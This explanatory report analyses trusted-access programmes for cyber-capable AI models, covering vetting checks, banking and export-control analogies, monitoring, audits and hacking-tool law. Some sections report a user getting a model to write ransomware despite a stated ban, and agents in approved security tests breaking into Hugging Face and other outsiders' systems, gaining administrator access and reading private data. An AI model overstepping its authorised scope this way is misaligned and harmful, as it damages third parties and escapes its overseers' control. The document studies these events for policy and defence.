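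In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the evidence that they can be trusted, as well as on the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. Anthropic was more cautious at the time and gave only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model.

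A limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In August, OpenAI split the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from general models and is meant for most defenders. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed nearly all the advanced requests that the models in Blue still refused.

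The newest of these models came out on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that OpenAI is offering it first to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that it could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands. Even an organisation with Red access needs separate approval to use it.

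OpenAI's admission rules have become stricter for individuals. In August, OpenAI said approved individuals could get both tiers, Blue and Red. By late November, individuals could apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says some have Red access as an exception. Blue access does not change what the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, refuse. An independent researcher who passes every check open to individuals therefore gets the same refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra as someone who has passed none.

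With the original GPT-6 Astra, the same researcher making the same request can get a different result depending on their employer. A Blue user can get fewer refusals in a workspace that OpenAI has approved for Red, but not elsewhere.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic ran two programmes side by side for about six months. Project Glasswing gave Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software, and the Cyber Verification Program served other vetted security professionals. On 6 October, Anthropic announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the verification programme would now have three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

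The admission rules below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, detecting attacks, assessing and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
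| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Evidence of identity | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie; organisations also give their legal name, address and business registration number | As for organisations in the first tier | As for organisations in the first tier |
| Evidence about the work | A description of it | Depends on the applicant: certifications, a credited vulnerability or an accreditation, for example | Proof of authority to test such systems, and details of what the second tier doesn't allow |
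| Who reviews it | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

For Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs only one of several credentials, such as a recent credit in CVE (the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) or accreditation from a body like CREST, which assesses testing companies. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services, employ at least two certified testers, and provide a recent client reference, test report or statement of work.

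A company's own red team has to name its leader, document the company's security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and mass destruction of data. It also bans any request with stated malicious intent. Approval changes which requests the company allows, but because of these bans it still judges what approved users ask for. It warns them that its safeguards may block some permitted work.

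### Google's programme for organisations

Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Flynn (2026), a Google vice-president, writes in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the program has more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose technology many others rely on. Other Google Cloud customers can use the same code-repair agent, CodeMender, but with publicly available models.

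According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company checks an applicant's security history and its "record of ethical operations". This comes closer to testing whether the organisation is honest than checking a registration number does, but Google doesn't explain what would count against an applicant. Partners may carry out dual-use tasks, such as authorised attack simulations and malware analysis, for defensive or academic purposes.

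Google also tried to make the model itself more useful for defence than for attack. Its product and security leads say they prioritised fixing flaws over exploiting them, as quoted in The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026). If that works, Google depends less on judging the user correctly, though a model that is good at finding flaws would still save an attacker much of the work.

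### What does each check establish?

A photo ID connects an account to a person, but many criminals have valid passports. ID checks are mainly useful for holding people accountable, because a company can ban a named person for good instead of closing one of many anonymous accounts, and the police know whom to look for. This should deter a consultant with a career to lose, but it will do little to deter a government hacker whose own state protects them.

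A business registration is weak evidence of honesty because it shows only that a company exists. In 2018, the US Justice Department said that the criminal group FIN7 had used a front company called Combi Security to recruit hackers. The company's website advertised penetration testing and listed several of the group's American victims as clients.

Evidence of past work is more informative than a claim of permission in a prompt because it is harder to fake. Earning a certification takes study and money, finding a creditable vulnerability takes skill, and a new company has to wait to meet a one-year age requirement. These requirements should lower the share of attackers among approved users, which justifies answering those users more freely.

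However, they measure competence more than honesty. The extortionist Anthropic linked with ShinyHunters claimed to have earned bug bounties from companies that were also victims. A government can train staff and wait a year, and it may not need a front company. In March 2025, the US Justice Department charged eight employees of i-Soon, a real Chinese security company, with hacking on behalf of Chinese government agencies.

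An accreditation is probably better evidence of honesty than a certificate, since an outside body has examined the firm and the firm could lose business if it misbehaved. The in-house team's confirmation that someone approves every test is more relevant still, because it concerns permission. But the team gives that confirmation when it applies, as a promise about future tests. When the team requests an exploit months later, Anthropic can't tell from the promise whether anyone has approved that particular test.

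Vetting an organisation also leaves uncertainty about the people in it. If 1 in 1,000 employees of approved firms would misuse their access, a team of 75 would have about a 7% chance of including at least one such person. Anthropic requires organisations in the upper two tiers to attest that they carry out background checks, so it relies on employers to reduce that risk.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that its vetting measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work together with other safeguards.

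One security practitioner's experience shows why the other safeguards matter. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes applying to Anthropic's programme in April, before the three tiers existed. Anthropic approved the application within a few days but said that writing ransomware would still be prohibited. Helton then got Claude Opus 4.7 to write ransomware. This was one user with a model that Anthropic has since replaced. The approval didn't prevent the failure, but it may not have caused it, because Helton doesn't report making the same request before approval.

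### How do banks use the same information?

Helton compares Anthropic's programme with the rules for American banks, which require more than an identity check. A bank first verifies the customer's identity, then learns enough about the customer to know what normal activity would look like. It reviews riskier customers in more depth and monitors them more closely.

Helton compares Anthropic's filters to the second step because they block activity that stands out. The resemblance is loose because banks check whether a payment is unusual for the particular customer. A large nightly cash deposit can be normal for a supermarket but suspicious for a dentist. A filter that blocks exploit development is instead based on whether the activity is dangerous in general. To copy the banks, an AI company would need to know which clients a tester was working for and when, and compare the tester's requests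 with those details.

The law also requires banks to report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, and forbids them to warn the customer. FinCEN received about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The reports include names, so investigators can connect reports on the same person from several banks.

AI companies don't seem to have an equivalent duty. Anthropic notified the authorities about GTG-1002, and the large developers publish reports on the attackers they catch, but each company largely decides what to pass on. If one company bans a tester for misuse, the tester could apply to another, which may see only a valid passport and a good certificate unless the companies share names.

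Official evaluations suggest that the banking rules help investigators more than they stop crime. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies. It estimated that more than 72% had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That figure leaves out any crime that the rules deterred, so it understates their benefit, but it still suggests that identity checks don't keep most criminals out.

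The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, evaluated the United States in 2016. It judged the American system strong in many respects, but found that investigators often couldn't learn in time who really owned a company. An AI company that accepts a business registration number has the same problem unless it also finds out who controls the business.

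Banks can also sometimes freeze money before it leaves an account, whereas an AI company can't take back a working exploit once a user has copied it. Knowing the user's name helps the police afterwards, but the victim may already have lost the data.

### The proposal for cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed similar checks for cloud computing. American providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, because foreign hackers had been renting American servers, which made their attacks harder to trace. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist in cyberattacks.

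The department had not issued a final rule when the administration changed in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order on AI that had called for the reports on model training. The proposed identity checks were based on a separate 2021 order, so they kept their legal basis, but the proposal stalled.

Such a rule would cover a different group from the AI companies' programmes. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented server never deals with the model's developer, so the developer can't check their identity, but the cloud provider could. The provider would learn who was renting the server but not necessarily what the model was doing there, and a user with enough hardware at home could avoid the check.

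### Who is left out?

Vetting favours people who already have the right credentials. O'Shei (2026) accepts in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that a head start for approved companies is useful, but points out that those companies depend on open-source software whose maintainers lack corporate security budgets. If attackers get similar models later, those maintainers will have to defend against them without having had the head start.

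The companies respond mainly by paying for some of the work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from nonprofits, critical infrastructure organisations and open-source maintainers. Credits solve the cost problem, but applicants must still qualify for access, and OpenAI guarantees neither credits nor access.

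In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. The scans work well for a maintainer who only wants to know where the flaws are, because Anthropic can run the models without giving anyone new access to them. They help less when a maintainer wants to investigate a suspicion or test a difficult fix. Anthropic also acknowledges that Project Glasswing's partners have found many vulnerabilities but not yet reduced the risk enough, so more findings may not be what an overworked maintainer needs most.

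Independent researchers have a stronger complaint, because they can get only Defense Access at Anthropic. That tier lets them confirm a vulnerability, which may be enough for many bug bounty hunters, but it doesn't cover exploit development in general. A freelance tester could register a company and might qualify for the second tier with one credited vulnerability in the company's name. But the company would then have to attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use, which makes little sense when the tester is the only employee.

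Access rules can reasonably favour organisations, which usually have more to lose, can supervise their staff, and can keep personal devices away from the model. But some of the best vulnerability researchers work alone, and a rule that admits only organisations excludes them whatever their record.

Researchers outside the United States face further obstacles. The certificates Anthropic names may be expensive or hard to obtain in poorer countries, although it accepts passports and national identity cards and recognises international bodies as well as British and American schemes. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are majority-owned from countries it doesn't serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate.

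The third tier raises a different problem for foreign applicants. US officials may be well placed to confirm that someone has permission to attack a power grid, but their review also reveals to the US government which systems a foreign grid operator considers worth testing. Anthropic replies that most infrastructure operators need only Defense Access. That access helps with everyday protection, but not with the riskiest tests, for which Anthropic created the third tier.

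### Should private companies issue the licences?

If the strongest models make penetration testers much faster, a company that controls access to those models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, has some of the power of a licensing authority. Testers would still be free to work without its permission.

OpenAI anticipated this objection in April. It said it didn't want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and proposed clear, objective criteria that software could increasingly apply. Axios quotes Fouad Matin, who works on security at OpenAI, as saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in this field.

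The current rules only partly follow that principle. A passport check is objective, but OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a judgement about importance and will tend to favour large, well-known companies. There may be good safety reasons to restrict GPT-6 Cyber to a small first group, but doing so means choosing among qualified applicants.

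Anthropic relies more on outside registers and accreditation bodies, so an applicant can predict fairly well what will count. But meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the rules don't include an appeal to anyone outside the company.

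AI companies' power over access also affects what security firms can sell. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product that uses this access for customers, and doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI limits ordinary Daybreak access to internal work and directs firms with outside customers to a partner programme. OpenAI also sells its own security product, Codex Security, so it has a commercial interest in some of these decisions.

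A public licensing body would normally publish its grounds for refusal and allow appeals, but it would probably be slower. OpenAI changed its tiers several times between February and November as its models improved, and a regulator might have spent those months consulting on the first version. Defenders can also apply to more than one company, which limits the damage from one bad decision, though less so if all the companies ask for the same credentials.

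The objections are strongest if the alternative is open access. If the company would otherwise refuse exploit development to everyone, an imperfect programme helps the defenders it admits and leaves the rest no worse off. Excluded defenders could still reasonably ask for an appeal to someone outside the company, or for a way to qualify without an employer.

### Stolen and borrowed accounts

An approved account is more valuable to an attacker than an ordinary one because it gets fewer refusals and carries someone else's good reputation. The activist Anthropic calls GTG-50029 used only stolen API keys and so never had to pass a check.

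The companies have responded by making accounts harder to steal. For individual access to Daybreak, OpenAI requires a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at sign-in. OpenAI also switches off sign-in by password or text message, so a thief who tricks the owner into revealing a password can't use it to sign in.

Anthropic requires users of Defense Access to replace API keys at least every seven days. That limits how long a stolen key works, but a fast attack can be over within hours. Anthropic will stop allowing API keys in this tier on 15 December, and for the two higher tiers in its developer console, it already requires customers to turn them off. These rules don't help if an intruder takes over a computer where an approved user is already signed in.

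Security keys also can't stop an approved user from willingly giving the key to a friend or typing in the friend's requests. The selfie that Anthropic may ask for when someone applies shows who was holding the phone that day. The company has to look at later activity to notice that someone else is now making the requests.

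## What keeps approved users to their approved purpose?

Later activity can also show that an approved user has stopped following the rules. A tester whom OpenAI or Anthropic approves in March, with genuine credentials and honest plans, could use the model to attack a former employer in June. Both companies therefore set conditions that apply for as long as the user has access.

Anthropic requires members of its Cyber Verification Program to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. By default, people review what its automated systems flag. Customers who already have a data retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping their conversations. Anthropic is also preparing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes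 it as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Eligible organisations will be able to store the data on cloud systems they control. This protects their secrets, but an investigator might have to ask a suspect's employer for the evidence.

Anthropic limits organisations in the upper two tiers to 75 and 25 users, including administrators, and only members of the testing team named in the application may join. If an organisation exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

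Approval covers independent bug bounty research and work on an organisation's own systems. Work for customers needs a separate approval, even for firms whose main business is testing customers' systems, and those firms' staff must review the results before a customer receives them. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves customers without this approval, but it would have trouble detecting the violation because a scan of a customer's network looks much like a scan of the firm's own.

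OpenAI uses monitoring, account security, restrictions on approved use, and legal attestations, which are formal statements it can hold a user to. TechInformed reports that OpenAI plans to require more from users, including security commitments and reports of abuse, as models become more capable or more permissive.

| Purpose of the condition | Examples | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting misuse | Anthropic's data retention and human review; OpenAI's monitoring and abuse reports | Work that looks the same with and without permission; past conversations of exempt customers |
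| Preventing account theft | OpenAI's hardware security keys; Anthropic's short-lived API keys, or a ban on API keys | Misuse by the account's real owner |
| Assigning blame | Attestations; separate approval for customer work, with a named company officer who signs off | Users who don't expect anyone to catch or prosecute them |

Limits on the number of users help a little against both account theft and misuse, because there are fewer accounts to steal and fewer people to trust. The company can withdraw access to stop further misuse, but only after it has found some. Attestations don't directly prevent misuse, but they make it harder for a user to claim a misunderstanding.

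Outbound network controls come closest to enforcing a purpose. They limit which outside systems an organisation's computers can contact. If a tester's machine can reach only the systems listed in a client's contract, nobody has to judge the tester's intentions. Anthropic requires these controls in its upper two tiers, but relies on each organisation to attest that it has them.

### Project Glasswing

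Anthropic began its first attempt to restrict a model to approved defenders on 7 April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not plan to release to the public.

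Partners could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected the work to include penetration testing and examining compiled programs. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it learned.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. In October, Anthropic said that existing members would move to the Specialized tier.

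Even if 200 organisations were limited to 25 users each, 5,000 people could have access. If 1 in 1,000 users were willing to misuse the model, the programme would include about five such people on average, and the chance of it including none would be below 1%. The limit therefore reduces the risk at each organisation but can't remove it from a programme of this size.

A handful of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the project. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public two weeks later, based on documents and a person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The Next Web adds that the group, which met in a private online forum, gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

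*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a group with access to the model included someone who worked for a contractor. The group had reportedly used Mythos continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared, which suggests that Anthropic's monitoring had not caught it. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that the access went further. It doesn't seem to have published the outcome.

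The incident shows that monitoring for attacks is unlikely to catch an unauthorised user who does harmless work. To catch such a user, a company has to check who is connected as well as what they ask for. The incident is not evidence that a Glasswing partner broke its terms, because the access reportedly came through a contractor.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, so a leak was almost inevitable. He also thought China must already have the model, but this was a guess.

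A partner's findings can leak too. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them, so Glasswing's partners may hold details of many unfixed flaws. Microsoft has shared such details with outside security firms since 2008.

### Microsoft's early warnings

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies details of vulnerabilities shortly before Microsoft releases the patches, so that they can update their products to detect attacks. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement, and their contracts forbid them to take part in attacks, but the details would help an attacker as much as a defender.

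On 13 March 2012, Microsoft patched a severe flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Within days, a proof of concept appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised his own data in the code, and Microsoft said the code appeared to match information it had given to MAPP members.

On 3 May, Microsoft announced that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese maker of network security equipment, had broken its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft expelled the company. The investigation had taken about seven weeks, even though the leaked code was public and contained recognisable material. If someone had passed the same information privately to a few hackers, Microsoft might never have traced it.

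Microsoft faced that harder kind of case in 2025 with SharePoint, its software for sharing documents within an organisation. A researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, and Microsoft released patches on 8 July. The patches were incomplete, and attackers compromised hundreds of organisations that month. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, two of which it called state-backed. It had seen the first attempts on 7 July, the day before the patches came out, so those attackers can't have learned of the flaw by studying them.

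Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, told The Register that MAPP members had received details on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Childs thought a leak from the programme was the most likely explanation. Bloomberg reported in late July that Microsoft was investigating that possibility.

The timing fits a leak but doesn't prove one, since the attackers could have found the flaw themselves or heard about it elsewhere. ProPublica reported, for example, that Microsoft had engineers in China who maintained SharePoint. The attackers could have learned of the flaw through them, but that is no better proven.

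In August 2025, Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had stopped giving proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. These members, including those in China, would instead receive a general written description when the patches came out. Since 2021, a Chinese regulation has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the authorities within 48 hours.

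| Episode | What is established | What remains suspicion or is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Desktop, 2012 | Microsoft found that DPTech had broken its agreement, and expelled it | Who passed on the information, and why |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Attacks began after members received details and before Microsoft released patches | Whether any member leaked the details |
| New rules, 2025 | Microsoft withheld code from members in some countries, including China | Whether any of these members had misused the code |

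The new rules don't require proof that anyone leaked. Even an honest member might have to choose between its contract with Microsoft and the law at home, so Microsoft withheld the most useful material instead of relying on a promise. This hurts Chinese defenders, who must now protect their customers without the head start.

An AI company has more control over its partners than Microsoft has over its members. Microsoft can't see what a member does with a document, but OpenAI and Anthropic can usually monitor how a partner uses a model. They can also cut off the partner's access, though they can't take back what the partner has already saved.

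### Can an agent leave its approved purpose?

An AI agent can go beyond a clear contract even when its user is honest. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had left the boundaries of a security test that OpenAI had approved and was running with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and a user's account at another service.

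*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have entered outsiders' systems during security tests in four known cases. In one, from January 2026, the model said it believed the outsider's system was part of the exercise. It gained administrator access and read one person's private information. The model had misjudged whether it was authorised, which AI companies also struggle to establish about their users.

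OpenAI advises approved users to run security agents in isolated environments and to specify which systems and actions are authorised. In August, it also strongly encouraged but didn't require the use of auto-review, which checks actions that need elevated permissions before an agent carries them out.

CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's later finding that auto-review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. These are OpenAI's own tests, and auto-review might have missed some dangerous actions. The results are still a good reason to require auto-review wherever a company has removed other safeguards.

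Someone also has to act on the warnings. Axios reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its most intensive monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools.

OpenAI's new system for its own research is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects concerning activity. If a critical security boundary seems to be at risk, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An ambiguous alarm like the one in June should therefore now lead to a pause.

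OpenAI would find this rule harder to apply to approved customers. Most alarms about them would probably be false, and each pause could interrupt a legitimate test or the response to a real attack. Monitoring also requires computing, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses. At that rate, monitoring the $100 million of Mythos use that Anthropic offered to Glasswing's partners would take about $20 million of computing at the same prices.

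### Who could audit these programmes?

The companies mostly check their own programmes, and they can miss incidents even with full access to the records. Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had entered outsiders' systems, and missed one from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. The public learned of the January case in September.

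Outside investigators have had some access. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models did. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI, to assess the models' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days and concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

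The METR team had a known incident and a particular week to study, whereas an auditor of a trusted access programme would have to look for unknown incidents among hundreds of organisations. It could also be hard to find an independent auditor, because the firms with the right skills are often customers. CrowdStrike, for example, would be a poor choice to audit Project Glasswing because it was a launch partner.

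Governments are more independent but don't always have a right of access. Muncaster cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before release. American state officials can sometimes compel a company to produce records. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details about the Hugging Face incident, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. These powers help after a known incident, but they don't amount to regular inspection.

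Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over large security projects such as Glasswing. This body could also audit approved users if its members let it see their records and publish its findings, though Anthropic didn't propose that.

An auditor who read sessions at random would probably miss rare misuse. If 1 session in 10,000 involved misuse, a sample of 1,000 would have less than a 10% chance of including any misuse. The auditor would need to read about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it, and might not recognise it even then.

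Checking permission would be easier. If 5% of an organisation's tests lacked written authorisation, an auditor who asked for the paperwork on 60 randomly chosen tests would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one without it. The audit wouldn't catch a user who forged a document or hid a test, but it would provide evidence about particular tests in place of a general promise. The auditor would need a reliable list of tests, which is hard to compile for customers whose conversations the AI company doesn't keep.

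Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published how many approved users have lost access because of misuse. A US government order caused one publicly reported loss of access. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the June 2026 order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept their access.

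The number of revocations would help outsiders judge whether vetting works. But a low number could mean that approved users are honest or that the company rarely catches misuse. To tell these apart, outsiders would also need to know how many accounts the company reviewed, and whether it found the misuse itself or heard about it from a victim or a journalist.

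## How have laws on hacking tools and intrusion software dealt with purpose?

Since 2001, governments have been trying to write laws on hacking tools that stop attackers but spare the defenders who use the same tools. AI companies now need a similar rule. These laws are *purpose-based restrictions*, rules that allow or forbid an act according to what it is for. Legislators have had to decide whose purpose counts, because the people who write, sell and run a program may each intend a different use for it.

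### Programs made for crime

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to criminalise breaking into computers, intercepting data and sabotaging systems. Article 6 also covers making, selling, obtaining, distributing or possessing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for such a crime, if the person intends it to be used for one. The article exempts authorised testing and the protection of computer systems.

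The Council of Europe explains in its report on the treaty that the word "primarily" was a compromise. The drafters considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors could hardly ever prove this. They also considered covering every program, including lawful ones, which would have made guilt depend on intent alone. They settled on programs "objectively" designed or adapted mainly for crime, and expected this to exclude most dual-use tools. Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant directly intended the program to be used for a crime. Countries can opt out of the rules on programs, as long as they punish trading in passwords and other access codes.

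Germany put Article 6 into its criminal code in August 2007. Section 202c set a penalty of up to a year in prison for preparing a computer crime by making, obtaining or passing on a program whose purpose was to commit one. The government said the section did not cover general programming tools, but could cover a program even if crime was only one of its purposes. The law soon caused trouble for defenders. Feil Rechtsanwälte's *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007) reports that in September the magazine TecChannel filed a criminal complaint against Germany's information security agency for promoting John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords and so shows which ones are weak.

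Three people complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG). One ran a penetration-testing company, another taught computer science in Berlin and gave students scanning tools, and the third used Linux. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, told the court that nobody could assign a program one clear purpose, because its purpose depends on the situation in which someone uses it.

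In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) turned the complaints away only because it read section 202c so narrowly that it didn't apply to the complainants. The court began with the dictionary meaning of "purpose", which is something a person intends. A program can be suited to crime, even especially suited, without having crime as its purpose. For the section to apply, someone must have developed or modified the program in order to commit a crime, and that intention must show outwardly, for example in the program's design or in advertising and sales aimed clearly at illegal use. Section 202c therefore didn't cover the professor's main example, the network scanner nmap.

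The testing company had a harder case, since it also collected malware from dubious internet forums. The court accepted that criminals had probably written this malware for crime. The company's staff still committed no offence by obtaining it, because they meant to use it only with the system owners' permission and so were not preparing a crime. The court advised the company to reduce any remaining risk by documenting its procedures and its clients' consent. It also warned that passing such malware to possibly untrustworthy people, for example by posting it freely online, could be a crime if the sender expected and accepted its misuse.

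This reading protected most professionals, but a motion before a commission of inquiry in the German parliament (Bundestag, 2013) still referred to uncertainty at security companies and universities. It recommended a review of how the law affected the search for security flaws.

### What did the supplier believe?

The British equivalent, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, barely restricts the kind of tool it covers, applying to any "article", including any program or data in electronic form. A person commits an offence by making or supplying an article intending someone to use it for a computer crime, or by obtaining one for that purpose. It is also an offence to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for such a crime.

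The question of belief is difficult for security professionals, because someone who shares a testing tool may have no criminal intention and still expect that a few of its users will. The Act doesn't define "likely", so the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, a guide for prosecutors in England and Wales, suggests considering what the article can do and how much thought the suspect gave to who would use it. Sending it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals counts differently from posting it openly. Prosecutors should also consider whether the article is sold through legitimate channels, whether many people use it lawfully, and whether it was developed solely for crime. Mere suspicion that a buyer might misuse it isn't enough.

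| Law | What a court must find about the program | What it must find about the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Someone designed or adapted it primarily for computer crime | A direct intention that someone use it for such a crime |
| Germany, section 202c, as the court read it | Someone wrote or modified it for computer crime, and this shows in its design or marketing | Preparation of a computer crime, which includes expecting one and accepting it |
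| UK, section 3A, making or obtaining | No particular design | An intention to commit or assist a computer crime, or to supply the article for one |
| UK, section 3A, supplying | No particular design, though its functions can be evidence | The same intention, or a belief that criminal use is likely |

The British law therefore reaches further than the German one. In Britain, a supplier can be guilty for selling an ordinary dual-use tool to someone who has announced a plan to attack a bank. In Germany, the same tool wouldn't fall under section 202c, though the seller might be guilty of helping with the attack itself. The British approach also creates uncertainty for honest suppliers. The CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) argues that guidance for prosecutors can't protect researchers as well as a change in the law would.

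Prosecutors often avoid the hardest questions about a tool's purpose because they see the tool after someone has used it, when they can judge it by its victims instead of its code. Of the sentencing examples in the Crown Prosecution Service's guide, only one names section 3A. The defendant, Lewys Martin, had also attacked the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and the Kent police, so nobody needed to infer his purpose from his software. Another young man in the guide wrote a program for overloading websites, used it himself and sold it to others. The program was used in 1.7 million attacks. These cases are examples, so they don't show how common such prosecutions are.

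### The trouble with "intrusion software"

Export controls have to work earlier, because a seller who needs a licence must get it before delivering the product, so officials can't wait to see what the buyer does. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates such controls on weapons and dual-use goods among its member states. In 2013, when it had 41 members, it added "intrusion software" to its lists. Campaigners wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to governments that used them against dissidents.

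A program must meet both parts of the definition. First, it must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. Second, it must extract data, change data, or alter the "standard execution path" of another program so that that program carries out instructions from outside.

The member states controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Researchers could therefore keep exchanging malware samples, while a company that sold a complete system for infecting phones would need a licence. According to Just Security, experts involved in the negotiations said the states meant to curb trade in such systems, not the sharing of exploits among researchers. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for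 security research tools* reports similar assurances from officials, but points out that the controls on technology could still apply to researchers' work.

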